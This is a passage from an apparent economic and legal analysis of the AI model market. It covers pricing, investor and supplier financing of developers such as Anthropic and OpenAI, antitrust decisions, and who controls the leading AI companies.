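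OpenRouter also exists to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more than most. Demirer and colleagues used Azure's records to study a more typical set of businesses. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But one model accounted for more than 90 percent of usage at most of those firms, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Azure did not offer Anthropic's or Google's models at the time, and the only widely used models on it were OpenAI's. Many firms that used two models were presumably using two from OpenAI, so the data can't show how hard it is to leave a developer. Two of the study's four authors work for Microsoft and one for Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

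Price seems to matter less than expected, even when the product is identical. Demirer and colleagues compare companies that host the same open-weight model and estimate that a 10 percent price cut brings a host about 11 percent more tokens. The increase would be far larger if customers simply chose the cheapest host. However, the estimate relies on short-run price changes, and Z.ai lost most of its share of GLM-5.3 Flash in under three weeks. Customers may ignore small price differences but still leave when many cheaper or faster hosts appear.

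### A contestable market or a subsidised race

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes judging digital markets by several indicators: market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank, switching, and access to essential inputs. Entry, innovation and changes in rank suggest that the market for AI models is contestable, meaning newcomers can still challenge the leaders. The evidence on switching is mixed, and access to compute is poor for anyone without a lot of money. Du argues that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent.

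The same facts could fit a race funded by investors, with a shake-out still to come, as in the early digital-platform markets. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai were each spending two to three times their revenue in 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together burn more than $30 billion a year. The Chinese developers Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 凤凰网 reports, and DeepSeek's valuation was 163 times its annual revenue.

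Rhodium estimates that, despite these losses, four developers earn more from customers than it directly costs to serve them. It puts gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, at about 65 percent for Anthropic, 45 percent for DeepSeek, 26 percent for Z.ai and 18 percent for MiniMax. Investors mostly subsidise the training of the next model. If they stopped, developers could keep selling today's models at today's prices, but many could not afford to build better ones.

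Du's explanation for falling prices doesn't rule out a subsidy from investors. It attributes almost all of the decline to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper chips. But the software figure is whatever part of the decline the measured causes can't explain. Du had data on prices but not the developers' accounts, so price cuts funded by investors would count as technical progress. Du also infers that OpenAI had market power because it charged $15 per million tokens for o1 when DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1. That may be right, but it assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs and that o1 was no more expensive to run than R1.

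The view that the market is contestable fits models a few months behind the frontier very well. Dozens of companies can host them, and published weights would remain available if their developer failed. At the frontier, the idea of a subsidised race is more convincing. Two companies receive most of the revenue, flagship prices have not clearly fallen, and other developers have to spend far more than they earn to keep up. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, so a leader can lose its position, but Anthropic was already an established developer with rich backers.

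Price rises are hard to interpret as a sign that the race is ending, because a shortage of compute would push prices up in a competitive market too. Chinese developers have recently raised some prices, and Tunguz thinks sellers in general are moving from subsidies to profit margins, but OpenAI cut prices in July. There would be clearer evidence of whether the race is ending if a third developer won a large share of revenue, or if those now far behind stopped training frontier models.

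The low-priced end of the market also depends on investors' willingness to wait for returns. Most of the open-weight models that keep prices down come from Chinese developers with thin margins, and state-owned funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in China's AI industry. If that funding stopped, the existing weights would remain free to use, but each new closed model would reduce the pressure they put on the leaders' prices.

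## Ties between suppliers and developers, and competition law

Some investors in frontier AI developers are also their suppliers. In a typical deal, a cloud company or chipmaker buys shares in a developer, and the developer agrees to buy compute from it for years. The supplier gets revenue, a claim on the developer's future profits and sometimes the right to use or resell its models. The developer gets cash and access to scarce chips.

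Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that promises to spend $40 billion on its data centres over eight years. The cloud company can borrow against the $40 billion in contracted sales to build the data centres. Its investment covers the developer's first two years of payments, after which the money must come from customers or new investors. The cloud company profits as both a seller and a shareholder if the developer does well, but loses both its investment and a major customer if the developer fails.

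### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has since put in more than $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Korinek and Vipra note that the first $1 billion reportedly came with profits capped at 100 times the investment. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained rights to its technology and a share of its revenue.

OpenAI has gradually negotiated more independence from Microsoft. Under terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But other software makers could still buy direct access to OpenAI's models only through Azure. Quartz, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Microsoft later considered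 suing over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon because it thought the deal might breach its exclusive rights.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

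In 2019 OpenAI needed Microsoft far more than Microsoft needed OpenAI, but that is no longer clear. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future sales, so Microsoft would suffer badly if OpenAI could not pay. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models gives it some protection, because it could keep selling the existing models even if the two companies fell out.

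### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Anthropic buys from several suppliers. The table combines the terms in its stock-market filings, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The last column covers only recent investment agreements.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs to | When Anthropic can leave | Supplier's investment |
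|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google | $10 billion, and up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered | Up to $5 billion |
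| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | – |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It also expects to pay $125–150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031.

Only a small part of these deals fits critics' description of such arrangements as circular, meaning that the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. If Anthropic draws everything available under the 2026 agreements, Google will have supplied $30 billion, a quarter of the minimum it is owed, and Amazon $20 billion, less than a fifth of its minimum. The rest has to come from other investors and from Anthropic's customers, who can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

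The undrawn money comes with conditions. Google can postpone some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the financing could shrink when Anthropic needed it. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken Amazon's stake above a 12 percent cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can deduct them from payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

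These suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by its business partners, that carries no vote except where the law requires one. Google's ownership cap is 14.99 percent, and its stake of about 14 percent was worth roughly $135 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026). Either company can waive its own cap.

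Their commercial influence is greater. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers, and Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). All three also offer competing models. Anthropic has warned investors that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its plans to compete better (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

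Suppliers also depend on developers. By Sean's calculation, the minimum Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon equals about 19 percent of the future sales Amazon's cloud business has under contract. Anthropic can also move work between suppliers, because it has spent years building software that runs its models on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips.

Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors by leasing data centres that other companies build and manage for it. This makes it newly dependent on Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

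Outsiders have difficulty tracing all these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships. The two sides named each other in only four.

### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia invests in companies that use its chips, including many that rent them from someone else. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. At the same time, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rijo estimates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals now rely on Nvidia's processors. Only part of that money will reach Nvidia, since the cloud companies also have to cover buildings and power and keep a margin for themselves.

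In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round.

Nvidia can gain from both sides of a compute rental, as in a smaller deal between SpaceX and Reflection AI. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute until 2029, as Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Nvidia sold SpaceX the chips and owns part of Reflection AI.

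Developers depend on Nvidia more than Nvidia depends on any one of them, at least while it can sell every chip it makes. Investing in developers still helps Nvidia keep customers that might otherwise run out of money or switch to Google's or Amazon's chips. But it also means that in a slump, Nvidia's sales and the value of its shareholdings would fall together.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX data centres is unusual because SpaceX had built them for a competing model. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to provide capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies enlarged the deal several times. By October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December.

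SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, partly because of technical trouble. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. The site was therefore worth more to a tenant that could use it separately than to SpaceX.

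The deal has made SpaceX heavily dependent on Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that one customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. That share is about $5 billion, which is two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business and about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter.

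Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's argument to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it does not depend substantially on the contracts. SpaceX said it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce, or use the capacity for its own models. If that is right, the notice clause favours SpaceX, which would soon find a new customer, while Anthropic would have three months to replace a large part of its compute during a shortage. If the shortage ends, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered its prices.

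### Foreclosure and the case for integration

A cloud company that wanted to weaken a rival developer could refuse to sell it compute, charge it more, deliver late or keep the newest chips for itself. As a distributor, it could also drop the rival's models from its catalogue or make its own model the default.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when refusing to sell would pay. Suppose that a cloud company makes $3 billion a year in profit by renting compute to a rival, which uses it to earn $20 billion in sales. If the cloud company stops renting, a fraction *d* of those sales moves to its own model, and it keeps half of that money as profit. Refusal pays if:

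10 × *d* > 3

The cloud company would gain overall only if more than 30 percent of the rival's sales moved to its own model. If it also owns 14 percent of the rival, and the rival would lose $6 billion in profit, its share of that loss is $0.84 billion, which raises the threshold to about 38 percent. But if compute is so scarce that the cloud company can immediately rent the same chips to someone else at the same price, it loses only the $0.84 billion, and the threshold falls to about 8 percent.

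Suppliers' investments in developers can discourage foreclosure, while shortages make foreclosure cheaper. But a company that owns part of a rival has less reason to compete hard against it, because it shares the rival's loss on every customer it takes.

There is little sign so far of cloud companies refusing compute to rivals. Google sells large amounts of it to Anthropic, and long contracts make outright refusal risky for the supplier. The evidence of foreclosure is stronger in distribution. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules so that other companies' general-purpose chatbots had to leave its business service in January 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Meta later offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a fee.

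Supporters of integration argue that it removes one of two markups. Suppose a service costs $20 per unit to provide and buyers purchase 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. A single monopoly that sold both compute and models would charge $60 and sell 40 units. If a compute monopoly instead sold to a separate monopoly developer, it would charge the developer $60, the developer would charge customers $80, and customers would buy only 20 units. The two companies' combined profit would be $1,200, compared with $1,600 for the single monopoly.

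A contract can also provide this benefit without a merger. If it requires a developer to pay a minimum regardless of use, additional compute up to that minimum costs the developer nothing extra, so it has no compute markup to pass on for those units. Long commitments also make supply more secure. A cloud company will hesitate to build a campus for one developer if the developer can leave as soon as it opens, and the developer will hesitate to plan a large training run if someone else might outbid it for the chips. These are good reasons for long contracts, but weaker reasons for exclusive ones or for rights to a developer's confidential information.

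### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large companies have also obtained most of what a startup offers without buying it, by hiring its founders and best researchers and paying to license its technology. The startup uses the fee to pay its investors and continues as a smaller business. The table lists the main cases since 2024, with sums from press reports or the companies.

| Date | Companies | Payment | What the larger company got |
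|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | $650 million | Most of the staff and a licence |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | About $330 million | The chief executive, most of the staff and a licence |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Both founders, some researchers and a licence |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | $14.3 billion | The chief executive, some staff and 49 percent of the shares, without votes |
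| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, some researchers and a licence |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | About $20 billion | The founder, senior staff and a licence |

The structure of these deals affects whether American merger law requires companies to notify the government in advance. They must do so before a large purchase of voting shares or assets, and then wait while the government decides whether to investigate. Hiring people does not count as buying assets. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the startup can still license the same technology to others. Buying shares without votes doesn't normally require notice. A deal can therefore be complete before officials have seen any documents about it.

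The Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, even when companies did not have to report them. But officials have to discover unreported deals themselves, and it is difficult to send researchers back to a startup that has already lost its customers and plans.

Some of these startups might have failed anyway, in which case the deals may have saved jobs and done customers little harm. The Groq deal is more worrying because Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's in a market Nvidia already dominated.

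### What authorities have decided

The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide internal documents about their partnerships, and its staff published a study of the deals in January 2025. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, rights to revenue, and various rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could reduce other companies' access to compute and talent, make it expensive for developers to switch clouds, and give investors sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and some of the terms they studied have since changed.

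British and European authorities have mostly found that merger law did not apply. The table lists their main decisions.

| Deal | Authority and date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | UK, September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
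| Microsoft and Inflection AI | European Commission, September 2024 | A merger in substance, but the Commission had no power to review it |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Below the thresholds for review |
| Google and Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved to full control |

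The British decision on Inflection AI is the most important for future deals because the regulator treated a team of people and their know-how as a business that another company could acquire. Deals to hire a company's staff and license its technology therefore fall within British merger law if they are large enough. The other British decisions depended on thresholds and degrees of control rather than on whether the partnerships were good for competition. Under British guidance, officials may examine any shareholding of 15 percent or more for material influence, and Google's stake in Anthropic is capped just below that level. A smaller stake can still qualify if the investor has other forms of influence.

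American authorities have gone further in court, though in a case about search engines. The Department of Justice asked a judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it would lose an important investor, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. That September, the judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app.

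*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes several inquiries that were active in late 2026. The FTC was reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs, was using its control over those designs to help its own entry into data-centre chips. The Department of Justice was looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The concern is that Nvidia could steer the site's users towards its own chips and software. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' hardware.

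European officials are also looking at the Hugging Face purchase but may lack the power to review it. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in sales within the EU, and Hugging Face earns about $150 million worldwide. In 2024 the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company, after Italy referred the case. It approved the deal, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026, and a win for Nvidia would make it harder to review other purchases of small but important companies.

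### Where the law stops

Merger law does little to stop a company from becoming dominant without buying others. American law forbids monopolisation but allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product and to charge high prices once it has one. EU law likewise allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it. Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the revenue from AI models, and they reached that position largely by selling more rather than by taking over competitors.

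American courts also rarely force a company to do business with its rivals. If Google stopped offering its chips to other developers when their contracts ended, those developers would probably have a weak case unless they could show other exclusionary conduct. Authorities have more power when a merger creates the conflict of interest, because they can make fair access a condition of approval. The EU could also use its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into whether to apply the act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

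American competition law can apply to a foreign company whose conduct harms American customers, but it cannot make TSMC build another factory or make the Dutch government grant ASML an export licence. Other countries can use their competition laws against American companies. In September 2025 China announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions China set when it approved an earlier acquisition. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so protecting competition may not have been the only motive.

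Political influence is largely outside competition law by design. Under a doctrine from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, companies generally don't break antitrust law by lobbying for laws that would hurt their competitors, even if that is their purpose. The courts make an exception for sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a rival. A developer that persuaded Congress to adopt a licensing rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow would normally be safe from an antitrust suit.

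## Which individuals control the developers

At an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect a board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The five leading American developers, or their parent companies, have all changed this arrangement so that a few founders or a small non-profit body keep control even after outsiders have supplied most of the money.

Each chief executive can hold back a model, so the last column of the table lists who could hold one back against the chief executive's wishes.

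| Company | Who has the most votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who else can stop a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half together | The board, which Page and Brin can elect if they agree | The board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61 percent | In practice, only Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Elon Musk, 85 percent before the listing | In practice, only Musk | In practice, nobody |
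| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, in elections of directors | The board, which the Foundation appoints | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 50.1 percent, except on four board seats | The board, most of which a trust elects | The board |

### Shares with extra votes

Alphabet and Meta both have Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. Alphabet also has Class C shares with no votes. According to the companies' 2025 proxy statements, Page and Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes with about 6 percent of its shares, and Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes with less than 14 percent of its shares. Zuckerberg can therefore win a shareholder vote alone, while Page and Brin each need support from the other or from other shareholders. Zuckerberg is also Meta's chief executive and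 board chair, and he could replace the directors if they dismissed him.

SpaceX has the same two kinds of share. Before its listing, Musk held 12.3 percent of the Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those percentages imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Of these 186 shares, Musk held 12.3 in Class A and 80.5 in Class B, just under half of the total. His share of the votes was:

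(12.3 + 10 × 80.5) / (100 + 10 × 86) = 817 / 960 = 85%

Musk could have kept a majority of SpaceX's votes with far fewer shares. A founder who owns only ten-vote shares, while everyone else owns one-vote shares, needs just over one-eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1 percent, to hold a majority of the votes. If SpaceX had sold the public 5 percent more shares, all of them Class A, his share of the votes would have fallen only to about 84 percent.

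Fund overseers raised the same objection in a letter, though they gave lower figures for Musk's holdings, 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes. Fortune (2026) explains that only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he can't be removed without his own vote. His Class B shares alone also let him elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*.

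Two mergers brought Grok under these rules. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, as Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* reports. Musk already ran all three companies, so the mergers changed the legal form of his control more than its extent.

Control is also concentrated at some Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84 percent of DeepSeek in early 2025, according to corporate records, though the company has since sought outside investment. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board.

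### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and in 2019 created a profit-making subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to end the charity's control of the business, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The change removed the caps on returns and gave the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the shares.

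The Foundation has a right, separate from its shareholding, to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so later funding rounds could dilute its stake without weakening its control of the board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release. OpenAI also promised the Delaware attorney general that the company's directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

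The weakness in the Foundation's control of the company is that their boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, every company director, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's board. OpenAI agreed that at least two Foundation directors, one of them the safety committee's chair, would eventually have no seat on the company's board. But two directors would be a minority, and they would need to persuade colleagues who also run the business.

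OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). The filing was confidential, so it did not reveal whether Altman or other insiders would receive extra votes.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of the four requires further approval, and shareholders elect the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a company owned by seven founders casts 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote through a single share. Public shareholders cast the remaining 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock but have no vote in these elections.

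The founders' share carries no right to profits, and new stock cannot dilute it. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

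Under ordinary company law, the four directors whom the trust elects could together dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the founders' votes could not stop them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees themselves have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore cannot block a model directly. Under the company's safety policy as it stood in 2025, Amodei and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and shared their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead.

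The trust is also less secure than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes only on a few protected matters. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four current trustees are a health-charity executive, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They choose their own successors, which protects them from shareholders but also prevents outsiders from replacing them if they do the job badly.

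### Amodei's unease

In February 2026 Amodei told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". He said there was a certain randomness in who ended up leading companies that might soon power much of the economy. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) connects these remarks with Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would buy. Amodei concluded that the governance of AI companies, including his own, needed close scrutiny, that wealthy people should give more away, and that governments should tax extreme fortunes more heavily. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

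The pledge reduces the founders' wealth but not their control. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic's stock. If they gave away 80 percent of it, they would own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. They acquired this power after Amodei had voiced his unease. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders.

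That is a reasonable purpose if the founders are more willing than investors to give up profit for safety. But it relies on their character, and someone worried about accidental power would want to avoid that. The trust's four board seats are a better answer to Amodei's concern.

On the day OpenAI announced its IPO filing, Altman similarly argued in a post that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026)). He proposed distributing the technology widely, which would not change who controls OpenAI.

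### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. They accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them. No investor could overrule them, because OpenAI's charity controlled the business and the charity's directors chose their own successors.

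The directors had spent far longer on the case against Altman than on what would follow his dismissal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had set them out in a 52-page document. But the board gave Microsoft almost no warning and never gave the staff a detailed explanation.

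Brockman resigned the same day. Three days later Microsoft announced that he and Altman would lead a new research group there, and it offered jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned.

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The company already had data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff could have resumed much of their work there. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had feared a mass departure. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The number of signatures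 on the letter is therefore weaker evidence of their confidence in Altman than it appears.

Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. As concessions to the directors, Altman and Brockman came back without board seats, and OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

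OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make employees stay, and little of the company would have been left without them. The decision might have lasted if the directors had won over senior staff first, or if Microsoft had been unwilling to hire the other employees.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

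Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had wanted his children to inherit that control (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Altman was Musk's opponent in the case, but older evidence also suggests that Musk sought control. In a 2017 email that the litigation made public, Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over a future human-level AI. Sutskever also questioned in the email why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive.

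The trial also added detail about Altman's dismissal. Former directors and executives said he had resisted the board's oversight and alleged that he had been dishonest with senior staff. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Another former director, Helen Toner, testified that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had supplied the documents behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati was meanwhile in touch with Altman about his possible return.

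After deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public (2026)). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune (2026)), and Musk announced an appeal. OpenAI's restructuring remains in place, but no court has decided whether founders may turn a charity of this kind into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For now, OpenAI's promises to the two attorneys general restrain it more than any court judgment does.

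### Restraint and commercial pressure

Supporters of these structures can point to promises that companies kept even after the promises became burdensome. In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, with a majority to come later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). It gained the right to elect a majority in February 2026 and kept that right when the company went public. OpenAI's charity still appoints the company's board, although management had proposed ending its control.

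At least as many such structures were dropped or never adopted. OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

Public benefit status is a weak restraint by itself. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders, but largely leaves them to decide how to balance the two. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over that balance, so members of the public harmed by a model cannot use this law against the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, but the company's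 listing was still a record.

A company's debts can constrain its directors even when its creditors have no votes. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. The company would still have to pay if its board delayed an important model. The listing and an accompanying private sale brought in about $117 billion, enough to cover that year's commitments, so the directors have more freedom now than they would if the company were short of cash. Competition also puts pressure on them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will not slow frontier development alone and that it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

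These structures appear to protect management from shareholders quite well, but they have done much less to limit management's power over everyone else. The clearest case of a company dropping a plan to loosen control involved two attorneys general, who could act without the support of the company's staff or investors.

### Employees' leverage as AI does more of the work

Employees are one of the few groups that have been able to overrule the people who formally control a developer, though they don't always use that power for the same ends. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The later protest was far smaller, and technology companies had been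 cutting jobs by then.

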